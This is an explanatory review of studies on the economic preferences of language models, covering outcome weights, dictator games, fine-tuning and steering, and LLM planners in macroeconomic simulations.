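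Growth had another disadvantage, because even in its lower version the economy grows faster than in the baseline, whereas inequality and pollution improve in one version and worsen in the other. People also want growth largely because it brings jobs and makes debt easier to carry. The experiment holds unemployment and debt fixed when it measures the effect of growth, so it captures only the value of growth apart from those benefits.

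No economists, ministers or voters scored the same scenarios, so the experiment has no human baseline against which to measure a lean. Most conservatives also dislike unemployment and bank failures, so the inequality and environmental effects are better evidence for Chupilkin's reading. But human experts might well have reacted to those just as strongly.

### Do other models use the same weights?

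Chupilkin repeated the fiscal stimulus scenarios with four other models, all of them now old.

| Outcome | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −41.7 | −12.1 | −22.6 |
| Environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −10.4 | −6.8 | −15.4 |
| Inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.9 | −9.2 | −17.4 |
| Financial instability | −12.9 | −15.0 | −6.7 | −8.5 | −13.2 |
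| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −2.4 | −1.7 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +2.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

All five models gave unemployment the most weight. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unemployment had an effect of 42 points, more than the other six effects combined (38). By those weights, it would choose a stimulus with low unemployment and the worst forecast on everything else over one with high unemployment and the best forecast on everything else. However, a fiscal stimulus is an odd policy for this comparison because its usual purpose is to create jobs, so a finance minister of any political leaning has good reason to reject one that leaves unemployment high. GPT-4o also gave debt slightly more weight than inequality, which doesn't fit the left-leaning description very well.

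Chupilkin's December 2025 revision of the paper changed one of its main findings. In the July version, growth was the least important outcome in most scenarios. The revised abstract lists high growth first among the models' strong preferences, along with low unemployment and low inequality, and still ranks inflation and debt lower. The weight on growth therefore depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the scenarios or which models answer. The weights on unemployment and inequality seem more robust, since they were strong in both versions, even when the model was setting monetary policy.

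The revision also tested how scores change with different numbers and found loss aversion, meaning that a loss affects scores more than a gain of the same size. This may help explain why growth had a weak effect in July, when both growth forecasts were gains.

### Splitting a pot of money

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a much simpler choice to measure concern for equality. The study is a US Federal Reserve Board staff working paper and does not represent the Board's views. They tested models that anyone can download, most of them small: versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 4.

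In their dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split it that way, and if B refuses, A keeps everything, so a Player A who wants only money should offer nothing. In one version of the game, the model advised Player A. In two others, it played as Player A, with the game described either in the third person or as a deal between "you" and "me". The table shows the approximate average offers implied by the researchers' regressions for six of the models.

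| Model | Advising A | Playing A, third person | Playing A, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most models split the pot roughly evenly in at least one version. The size of the pot hardly mattered, but it mattered a great deal whether the model played Player A or advised Player A. As Player A, Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half, and Mistral Small 3.2 gave away 51% or 29%, depending on the description. As advisers, both told Player A to keep almost everything. An adviser who looks after a client's interests would do the same, so this advice need not show that the models give less weight to equality. An official who knows how a model allocates money itself could still be wrong about what it will advise.

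To turn offers into a measure of preference, Cook and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

U = own pay − α × shortfall − β × advantage

The shortfall is how much less the chooser has than the other player, and the advantage is how much more. So α measures the chooser's dislike of being behind, and β measures the chooser's dislike of being ahead.

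Suppose the pot is $100 and Player A starts with all of it. Giving away a dollar costs A $1 but reduces A's advantage by $2, because A has a dollar less and B a dollar more. The gift therefore raises A's utility if 2β > 1, or β > 0.5. This holds for every dollar until the two have equal amounts. Giving another dollar would leave A both poorer and behind, so A stops at an even split. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 100 − 60 = 40 to A, and an even split is worth 50. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60, which is more than 50, so A gives nothing.

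An even split shows only that β is above one half. To estimate how far above, Cook and colleagues assumed that models choose with some randomness and make large mistakes less often than small ones. They report the results as logarithms and swap the usual meanings of α and β. When converted to the usual scale and notation, their estimates of β are between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17, and Gemma 3, which has no estimate because it always offered nothing and so left no variation to estimate from. They compare their results with averages of 0.42 and 0.49 for the two parameters in experiments on people, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality considerably more than people do.

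The direction of that comparison is probably right, since both human averages are below one half and most of the models' estimates are above it. The size of the difference is not reliable, because a strong dislike of inequality and a small amount of randomness can have the same effect on offers in this game. For Phi 4, the estimates are a β of about 1.5, an α of about 1.8 and randomness of 0.31. With half that randomness, a β of 0.99 and an α of 0.66 predict exactly the same offers. A β above 1 would also be a strange preference, because a chooser who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the gap.

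Some offers may reflect training data about the game more than any preference. Part of Phi 4's justification for offering 40% was that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". That reasoning suits the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if Player B refuses. In this version, Player A keeps the whole pot if B refuses, so A doesn't need B's consent. When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade, several models moved towards offering nothing.

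### Equal pay or more revenue

The dictator game is a rather distant comparison for planning, because a planner normally divides resources among other people and keeps no share. The February 2026 version of *EconEvals*, by researchers at Harvard and Penn State, includes a closer test, in which a model assigns a company's tasks to four workers over 30 rounds. Its instructions are to maximize revenue and to minimize differences in the workers' total pay. These goals conflict, and the instructions don't specify how to balance them.

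The conflict arises because pay depends only on the size of a worker's tasks, while revenue also depends on the worker's productivity. For example, suppose one worker earns the company $1 per unit of work and another earns $19, and they split a 50-unit task and a 10-unit task between them in each of two rounds. Giving the better worker the large task both times brings in $1,920, but that worker is paid for 100 units and the other for 20. Taking turns brings in $1,200 and pays each of them for 60 units. In the real test, equal pay cost the company about 30% of its revenue.

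A score of 0 means the model chose equal pay, and 1 means it chose maximum revenue. Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's scores across 18 runs, so low reliability means the model's choices varied more from run to run. The table shows six of the 16 models, which date from May 2024 to November 2025.

| Model | Score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 |
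| Grok 3 Beta | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only one of the 16 models to lean towards revenue, and all the others scored below 0.35. Nearly all the models did well in separate runs where they had to pursue just one of the goals, so lack of skill does not explain these leanings. Average scores can mislead, though, because a model may switch between quite different policies between runs, as Claude 4.1 Opus did. Every one of its runs ended either below 0.4 or above 0.8.

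These scores show a consistent preference in this task, but they are weak evidence about the trade-off that governments face. The workers' combined pay is the same however the model assigns the tasks, so the company bears the whole loss from making pay more equal. Redistribution through an income tax, by contrast, can reduce total income. Equal pay is also the easier goal to check, since a model can check whether the gap has closed but not how much more revenue it could have earned. *EconEvals* uses the scores mainly to rank models against each other and does not treat 0.5 as a neutral point.

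The ranking lines up with a measure of political slant described in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, judged nearly all the models to lean left. In *EconEvals*, the companies whose models most favoured equal pay were also those whose models Americans saw as further left. But the comparison covers only four companies, and their order would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

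### How much does the future count?

Many economic policies require sacrifices now for gains later, so a planner's patience affects decisions about debt, investment and pollution. Cook and colleagues estimated a language model's patience with a simulated job search. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and a new wage offer each day. Accepting an offer ends the search, and the worker earns that wage from then on.

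The lowest wage a worker accepts shows how much she values the future. Suppose the unemployment benefit is $50 a day and each job offer is equally likely to pay $80 or $120 a day. A worker offered $80 can take it or wait for $120. The two choices are equally good if she values a dollar tomorrow at 60 cents today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.6. A more patient worker has a higher discount factor and would turn down the $80.

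The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, far below usual estimates for people. At 0.8 per day, a dollar received in ten days is worth about 11 cents today. These values are unlikely to describe a general attitude to time, because a model that accepted any wage above the average would look just as impatient. If the benefit were one standard deviation below the average wage, that rule would imply a discount factor of about 0.71. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and description, and the smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer.

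*EconEvals* produced far more ordinary figures by asking models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum later. GPT-5 chose as if the yearly interest rate were 4.9%, Claude 4.5 Opus 5.3% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11.3%. At 5%, a dollar received in a year is worth about 95 cents today. These models are larger and newer than the ones in the job search, which may explain some of the difference in results. But the question is also much simpler, and a model can answer it by recalling a normal interest rate.

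### What models recommend when nobody supplies a forecast

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked 20 chatbots from 2023 and 2024 for policy ideas in ordinary prose. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also published the report. Each chatbot received 30 prompts on each of 27 topics. One prompt, for example, asked it to discuss how the United States could refine its housing policy. GPT-4o mini then labelled the answers left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated every chatbot's recommendations as mostly left-leaning.

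The labels depend on where GPT-4o mini puts the centre, and it is one of the models whose leanings are in question. Rozado also uses a measure that doesn't need a model as judge, comparing the chatbots' vocabulary with speeches in Congress, where Democrats more often say "minimum wage" and Republicans "government spending". All the chatbots' vocabulary was closer to the Democrats'. When the same method was applied to American news outlets, its results had a correlation of 0.80 with an independent rating of their bias. Rozado cautions that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English.

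The bigger limitation for economic planning is that the topics include gun rights, immigration and voting as well as energy and health care, so a chatbot could get a left-leaning average mostly from its views on social questions. In an earlier study by Rozado, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, models' economic proposals for the European Union included support for public housing, rent control, higher minimum wages, progressive taxes and less income inequality.

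A recommendation like rent control depends on both values and predictions. A model may suggest it because it gives great weight to poor tenants' welfare, or because it predicts that rents will fall without any loss of housing. Most economists also care about poor tenants, but they do not expect rent control to lower rents without some loss of housing.

GPT-4o mini's weights from Chupilkin's experiment can illustrate how a model's recommendation depends on both its weights and its forecasts. Suppose a cash transfer to poor households would lower the Gini coefficient by one point, which would add 3.6 points to the score. If the model predicts that the transfer will also raise inflation by one percentage point, that subtracts 2.4, and the model favours the transfer by 1.2. If it predicts a rise of two percentage points, that subtracts 4.7, and the model opposes the transfer by 1.1, although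 its weights are unchanged. A model that predicted the higher inflation but gave equality twice the weight would also favour the transfer, so a user cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it reflects a lower inflation forecast or a greater weight on equality.

Chupilkin's design largely avoids this problem because the scenario states the consequences. But some of the 128 combinations are hard to believe, such as high growth with high unemployment and stable banks with soaring debt, and a model may give less weight to a forecast it rates as unlikely. Rozado's prompts state no consequences, so his results reflect both the weight models give to outcomes and the outcomes they predict.

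The way to correct a model's advice depends on whether the problem is its predictions or the weight it gives each outcome. If a chatbot recommends rent control because it underestimates the effect on housing supply, better evidence in the prompt might change its advice. If it estimates the effect correctly but gives more weight to lower rents for current tenants, more evidence will not help, and the user has to say how much each outcome should count.

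### Are these preferences stable?

Researchers do not seem to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on Chupilkin's scenarios yet. The closest recent work, Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), concerns risk. They had twelve models choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Each model had to answer with a single letter.

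Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of a preference directly in models they could download. A language model gives every possible next word or letter a numerical score before it picks one, and the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" shows how strongly the model favours one option. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep these scores hidden, so for their models Buchanan and Foster asked the same question many times and counted the answers.

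All twelve models avoided risk, but to different degrees, so models from different developers chose different portfolios when asked the same question. They almost never picked an investment that was worse on both risk and return, and if they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C. But moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model favoured it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change a model's preference between those two, although it should make no difference.

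These shifts mostly changed how strongly the model preferred an option, and changed its choice only when it rated two options almost equally. This matters for economic policy because officials often most want advice on close decisions. It also affects Chupilkin's numbers, which measure strength of preference on a scale from 0 to 100. Chupilkin does not report shuffling the order of the seven outcomes, so part of an outcome's weight could come from its place in the list.

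## Where do these leanings come from, and can they be changed?

A model's economic leaning could come from its pretraining text, from the examples and feedback used to turn it into an assistant (post-training), or from the wording of the prompt. Researchers can test the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it, and the effect of the prompt by asking one model the same question in different words. The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate, because a clean test would require training two copies of a model from scratch on different economic texts. That is expensive, so researchers mostly look for patterns in existing training data or train a finished model a little further.

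### Before and after post-training

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* compares two open Qwen3 models with their base versions on the contested findings. Positive gaps and positive error scores both indicate a lean towards intervention.

| Model | Accuracy, all contested findings | Gap (points) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 44.3% | +11.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 52.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
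| Qwen3 8B, base | 46.3% | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 57.5% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

The researchers suggest that the leaning may start in pretraining, since both base models already have a gap, and that post-training can strengthen it. The evidence for a leaning in the base models is weak. Both gaps are smaller than the roughly 15 points that random guessing would produce if 58% of the guesses were intervention-oriented, the same share as in the published results. The base models' errors also split almost evenly between the two outlooks.

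The change during post-training is harder to dismiss. Both models became more accurate, which would narrow a gap caused by such guesses, but the gaps grew to more than 15 points and the errors began to lean towards intervention. Post-training may have made the models favour government intervention more, or it may only have made them choose their likeliest answer more consistently. Suppose a base model cannot work out a question and gives the intervention-oriented sign 58% of the time. An assistant that always gives its likeliest answer would choose that sign every time, so the gap and the lean in the errors would both grow even if the model weighed the evidence as before. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to each sign would help separate these explanations.

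Post-training methods differ between companies, which the researchers think may explain why some model families lean more than others. The companies keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot check this. Models from the same company also differ a lot. The gap is +12.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −3.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, while xAI's models range from +16.6 for Grok 3 mini to +1.6 for Grok 4.1 Fast. A company's general approach to post-training is therefore at most part of the explanation.

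Rozado also found that base models leaned left in their vocabulary, policy proposals and tone towards politicians, but much less than assistants did. On political quizzes, the base models scored near the centre. Every base model had a lower overall bias score than the least biased assistant.

Rozado warns that base models often give incoherent answers, which would hide a leaning. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) show how this happens on one of those quizzes, the Political Compass Test. They worked out its scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers, and found that a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option listed, averages exactly zero when the researchers vary the order of the options. A score in the centre can therefore come from a model with no consistent view.

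### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and had other language models label each document's politics. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the post-training data, which the researchers could obtain only for OLMo 3, political documents were rarer, but there were 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

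One category covers free markets, deregulation, privatization and competition. In the web text used to train Falcon 2, 1,153 of the sampled documents opposed such policies and 397 supported them. Across six datasets, opposing documents outnumbered supporting ones by between 2.4 and 3.4 to one. Opposition to free-market policies was not significantly stronger in OLMo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data, but support for the welfare state was stronger. If post-training pushes models towards favouring government intervention, this may be due more to praise for social programmes in the data than to criticism of markets.

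Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the data with the models' stances on eight policy issues, and found an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3's base model. They caution that this does not prove the data caused the models' stances. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the data and the models both take the left-leaning side on nearly every issue, which means supporting four of the policies and opposing the other four. If the strength of each stance varied at random between 0.1 and 0.9, the matching directions alone would produce a correlation of about 0.8.

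### Do models inherit the dominant school of economics?

A more specific claim is that models reproduce whichever school of economics is most common in their training text. By this argument, models will express orthodox views because orthodox economists dominate universities and journals, which makes most economic writing orthodox.

The premise about universities has good support, at least for the United States. In *The future of heterodox economics*, Ghilarducci, Knauss and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why a more varied economics has not taken hold there: "neoclassical hegemony" (neoclassical theory is the core of the orthodox mainstream), weaknesses in heterodox theory, and rigid training of students.

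The link between universities and training data is mostly inferred. Models also learn from newspapers, forums and campaign websites, and no published study seems to measure how much of a training set is neoclassical, post-Keynesian or Marxian. The free-market category used by Ceron and colleagues can't fill this gap, because it doesn't show which school of economics a text belongs to. An article against privatizing a railway might come from a Marxist, an orthodox economist worried about monopoly, or a commuter unhappy with the service.

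Their counts also complicate the claim. General text opposing free-market policies outnumbers text supporting them by about three to one, while orthodox economists often support these policies, most clearly on trade. A model may learn from both kinds of writing, and might then answer like an orthodox economist when the prompt asks for an expert and more like an opinion page when it asks for policy ideas. This would explain both the models' agreement with the Chicago panel and the left-leaning proposals that Rozado recorded, but nobody seems to have tested it.

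### Training a model on one outlook

The last step in the argument is that text with one outlook can shift a model's views. The experimental evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of texts. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo into two partisan models. LeftWingGPT's texts included articles from *The Atlantic* and excerpts from books by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT's 31,848 snippets included writing from *National Review* and the economist Thomas Sowell. Both models moved in the intended direction on all four political tests, but the texts covered politics in general, so the experiment shows little about economics.

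Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) came closer in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions with three sets of answers, all in dry academic prose: a right-leaning set that favoured free markets and low public spending, a left-leaning set, and a balanced one. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and holidays. A language model scored how far the answers had moved, with negative scores meaning a move to the right. The average shift was −0.19 after training on the right-leaning answers and +0.17 after the left-leaning ones. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, shifted by only −0.04 and +0.09.

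An opinion survey that needs no judge showed a weaker effect. GPT-4.1 scored +0.05 before the training, +0.01 after the right-leaning training and +0.07 after the left-leaning training.

Even ordinary business material can have this effect. Graham and colleagues also trained models on 62 practical questions about pricing, investment and similar topics, with answers that leaned one way or the other. This produced about three-quarters of the original shift. A finance ministry that fine-tuned a model on its own past advice could therefore change the model's views on unrelated subjects without noticing.

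Fine-tuning is also a risky way to correct a leaning. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions about social groups, 28% of the answers from GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on right-leaning economics contained extreme content, compared with none from the original model. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the general shift. With this mix, about half the shift remained after the left-leaning training, and the right-leaning training had a significant effect on only two of ten topics.

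These experiments support the idea that a model can pick up an economic outlook from text. They do not show that pretraining works the same way, because 200 examples at the end of training may have much more influence than the same text scattered among trillions of words. They also compare left with right rather than schools of economics, so the claim about schools, though plausible, remains largely untested. A closer test would continue the pretraining of one base model on post-Keynesian journals and of an identical copy on neoclassical ones, then ask both what happens when a bank makes a loan.

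### Examples, personas and disguises

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* tests the simplest method, showing the model one solved example before the question. The example came from a paper on a similar subject, and its result fitted either the intervention-oriented or the market-oriented outlook.

The examples had weak and uneven effects. On findings that fitted the market-oriented outlook, the models gave market-oriented answers 4.6 points less often after a market-oriented example than without an example, although the example should have helped. On the same findings, Claude Opus 4.6 was 11.2 points more accurate after an intervention-oriented example than after a market-oriented one, while Qwen3 14B was 18.3 points less accurate.

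The researchers conclude that one example does not remove the asymmetry, but their averages support this less clearly. After an uncontested example, the gap was only 1.8 points for closed models and 1.1 for open ones, mainly because accuracy on the intervention side had fallen. The example may not have caused this, since the runs with examples covered only findings for which the researchers had a suitable match. A smaller check used the same 89 findings with both kinds of example. In three open models, swapping the example changed the difference between the probabilities of the two signs by at most 0.11, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

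Giving a model several examples that share an outlook works much better. When Graham and colleagues put five of their slanted answers into GPT-4.1's prompt, its answers to new economics questions moved nearly as far as they did after fine-tuning. A model can use an opinionated answer as a pattern for its own answers, whereas a single research finding only describes what happened in another setting.

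A user can also give the model a persona. Cook and colleagues tested this in the dictator game with 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, a job, a home town and a short life story. For most models, the choice of persona explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in offers. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% of the pot and justified the offer by the accountant's professional sense of balance. Gemma 3 was the exception, because the choice of persona explained 65% of the variation in its offers. It offered nothing without a persona, but offered something when playing many of the characters.

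Those personas described people's lives, but Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models explicitly political ones, such as libertarian-left and authoritarian-right. The larger models' answers differed more clearly from role to role, but most models did not move in the intended social direction when they played the authoritarian left.

A short label can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), adding the label "left-libertarian" to a persona moved Qwen2.5 7B to the right by 2.83 points on the Political Compass Test's economic scale, which runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. Only 18 of the test's 62 statements count towards this scale, and switching one answer from one extreme to the other changes the score by 1.11 points on average, so the shift is as large as reversing two or three answers. The model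 may have associated "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do. Someone who wants a planner with a particular economic outlook should describe that outlook in full and check that the model's answers match it.

Cook and colleagues also removed the social setting by rewriting the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and keeps the position's full value if the buyer refuses. The trader still does best by giving nothing away. Llama 4 Scout, which had offered about 45% as Player A in the original game, offered nothing in this version. Offers also generally fell as other versions of the prompt made the two parties more anonymous or the division more abstract.

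The models' explanations suggest that the disguise worked partly because the models no longer connected the task with published research on the game. However, the disguise removed the reason for sharing as well as the familiar wording, since a fair-minded person might also share a windfall with a stranger and refuse a discount to a bank. The result therefore does not prove that the original offers were just imitation. It does show a practical danger, because a planner agent might allocate money differently when the prompt describes "accounts" instead of households.

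### Changing the model's internal activity

A control vector changes how a model behaves without retraining it or changing the user's question. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. To build the vector, Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the numbers for both prompts and subtracted one list from the other. Across many pairs, the differences point in a direction that roughly represents self-interest as opposed to fairness.

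Suppose three of the numbers are (2, 5, 1) after the self-interest prompt and (2, 3, 4) after the fairness prompt. The difference is (0, 2, −3). If a new question produces (1, 4, 2), adding half the difference changes this to (1, 5, 0.5). The later layers then process numbers closer to those of a self-interested agent, which makes the answer more self-interested. Subtracting the difference moves the answer towards fairness, and using a larger multiple strengthens the effect in either direction.

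Cook and colleagues built their vector from the currency version of the game, but it also worked on the original version. Steering strongly towards self-interest moved offers from around half the pot towards zero, and steering towards fairness moved them back towards an even split. Even Gemma 3 began to share, though only at extreme settings. Cook and colleagues chart the offers at each setting but do not give a single effect size. They found steering less effective in the job search, which is a bad sign for planning because it also tends to involve a series of linked decisions.

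Other researchers have steered models' political views in similar ways. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) reports a separate left–right direction in each of several layers, with the strongest ideological signal in the middle ones. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing a few attention heads (the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words) shifted the model's political answers in several languages.

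These methods need access to the model's internal numbers, so users of closed models cannot apply them. A vector may also capture more than the trait it is named for. Prompts about "rationally optimizing" agents probably also differ from prompts about fair ones in tone and vocabulary, and the vector will include some of those differences.

### What could a neutral planner be?

Anyone who corrects a leaning has to decide where the centre is. Debevc and colleagues point out that zero on the Political Compass is not the average opinion of any real population, and that the test has hardly changed since 2001. Even Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Either GPT-4.1 started left of centre or the balanced answers leaned right, and nobody can say which without agreeing on a centre. Iazdi found that Brazilian economists did not even agree on what "orthodox"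 and "heterodox" mean.

Ceron and colleagues consider real neutrality impossible and ask developers to document their training data instead. Rozado wants AI systems to be accurate about facts and neutral on most lawful questions of value. A chatbot can stay neutral by declining to take sides, but a planner agent that has to set a tax rate cannot, because any rate favours somebody.

The planner could follow the consensus among economists. This is sensible for factual questions on which they largely agree, and it is easy to check against records such as the Chicago panel's votes. It works badly where economists are split, because the largest group may be only a third of them, and the models tested so far rarely convey how divided the profession is. Even when economists agree, they have no special authority on how much a society should value equality.

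Another option is to present several schools of economic thought, which would show an official that some disagreements are about how the economy works and not only about what people want. But somebody has to choose the schools and how much space each one gets, and a model may describe an unfamiliar school badly. The official also still has to make a single decision. A planner could test each proposed policy under every school's assumptions. If one policy does reasonably well under all of them, the official doesn't have to decide which school is right.

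The planner could also state its assumptions and let the user choose. Saez's tax formula shows what this might look like. The table gives its rates for high incomes when the Pareto parameter is 2. The rows vary how much society values an extra dollar for high earners, and the columns vary how strongly incomes respond to tax.

| Value of an extra dollar for high earners | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 |
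|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 61.5% | 44.4% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 33.3% |

Research can help choose the column, but the row is for voters and their representatives to choose. A planner that gave only 50% as its answer would hide both choices. The table is not neutral either, because the formula comes from orthodox economics and users can choose only among the assumptions it includes. Many users would also accept whichever answer the model listed first.

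Stating its assumptions still seems the best starting point for a planner agent, because this separates the questions that evidence can settle from those it cannot. The planner can use consensus values as defaults for the factual inputs, as long as it also reports how widely economists' estimates vary. Competing schools of economics matter most when they reject the formula itself, since changing the inputs cannot represent that objection.

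## How do economic assumptions enter a planning simulation, and do they change its results?

When a planner agent sets a low tax on high incomes, the choice can look like the model's economic opinion. It may instead follow from decisions the researchers made before the model produced a word. Economic assumptions can enter a planning simulation through:

- the goal the planner has to pursue
- the policies it can choose from
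- economic principles in its prompt
- the behaviour of the simulated people
- the baseline for judging its results
- the model's own leanings.

Only the model's own leanings would carry over to a different simulation, and the researchers' choices can easily hide them.

### A planner with three textbook ideas in its prompt

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Dynamic Macroeconomic Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model acts as planner for 50 simulated people, who are also language-model agents. Once a year, the planner receives several years of figures on unemployment, inflation, growth, wages and equality, along with its own past policies. It then sets a tax rate for each income bracket, within fixed limits, and an inflation target. The people adjust their behaviour every month.

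The planner's instructions draw on three ideas from economics. According to the Laffer curve, tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between, so above the peak a higher rate brings in less money. The Taylor rule ties the interest rate to inflation and to output or unemployment. Under the Phillips curve, inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low. The planner is supposed to use these ideas to redistribute as much as it can without hindering economic activity, and to balance inflation against unemployment.

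In the eighth year, a natural disaster sharply reduces productivity. Prices rise, GDP falls, unemployment jumps to 20% and the equality index falls below 50%. Productivity recovers after five years. Inflation then settles at around 1%, unemployment falls to 10% and equality rises above 50% again.

Chen and colleagues credit the planner's principles and its reflection on past results for handling the shock well. But much of the recovery could have come from the return of productivity, which the planner does not control. Comparing the results with other simulations doesn't show how much the planner contributed, because most of those simulations also have different households. In those with rule-based households, GDP recovered better, but equality stayed below 50% and inflation swung between −60% and 60%.

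The fairest comparison is with EconAgent, which also has language-model households but keeps its policies fixed. Its economy had more equality than the planner's just after the disaster but a weaker recovery. The prompt could explain this difference, because it told the planner not to let redistribution hinder the economy. Chen and colleagues do not report a run without the three principles or name the model behind the planner, so it is unclear how much the model itself contributed. Language models already tend to agree with mainstream economists, so the planner might have acted much the same without the principles.

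Economic assumptions also affect how researchers interpret the results. Chen and colleagues attribute EconAgent's weak recovery to its high equality, citing the economist Simon Kuznets on growth and inequality. The simulation did not test that explanation, and another economist could have blamed the fixed tax schedule.

### Economics in the equations

Chen and colleagues built their simulation on EconAgent, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Model-Empowered Agents for Simulating Macroeconomic Activities*. In the original version, GPT-3.5 Turbo plays 100 households, which decide each month whether to work and what share of their money to spend, and fixed equations determine everything else in the simulation.

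Li and colleagues checked the economy's realism partly with Okun's law, the pattern that output grows slowly when unemployment rises, and found a correlation of −0.92. But everyone who works supplies the same 168 hours a month at the same productivity, so real output is exactly proportional to the number of people working. If 90 people work instead of 95, output is 5.3% lower. The correlation therefore follows almost entirely from how the simulation calculates output. It also means that a planner in this economy can raise real output only by getting more people to work.

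The Phillips curve depends more on the households. When people stop working, the economy makes fewer goods, and the shortage pushes wages up. That may be why households with fixed rules produced the opposite of a Phillips curve. The language-model households produced the expected curve, with a correlation of −0.62, because they spent less when unemployment was high. Li and colleagues had put economic keywords such as "unemployed" in the prompts so that the model would apply economic principles. A planner that follows the Phillips curve is therefore governing simulated households run by a model that has also learned from text about how unemployed people behave.

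EconAgent's version of the Taylor rule could mislead a planner that takes the textbook version for granted. With the settings Li and colleagues used, the interest rate is

r = 1% + π\* + 0.5 × (π − π\*) + 0.5 × (4% − u)

where π is inflation, π\* the inflation target and u unemployment. (The rate cannot go below zero.) Suppose inflation is 2%, unemployment is 4% and the target is 2%, which gives an interest rate of 3%. If a planner raises the target to 4% to help the unemployed, the rate rises to 4%. The usual Taylor rule has actual inflation where this one first has the target, and under that rule the same change would lower the rate to 2%.

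Households also reacted unusually to higher interest rates. Li and colleagues found that they became slightly more willing to spend, whereas textbooks generally expect people to save more or borrow less. If Chen and colleagues kept both features, the two reversals could partly cancel out, and a planner with textbook beliefs might get the expected result for the wrong reasons.

Other simulated people hardly spend at all. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town of 100 language-model agents, based on part of Pokhara in Nepal. The town has no planner, but some of the experiments resemble policies. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they held 96.7% of the money about two weeks later. Real people usually spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, though often over a longer period. A planner that tested stimulus payments in this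 town would therefore conclude that they have little effect.

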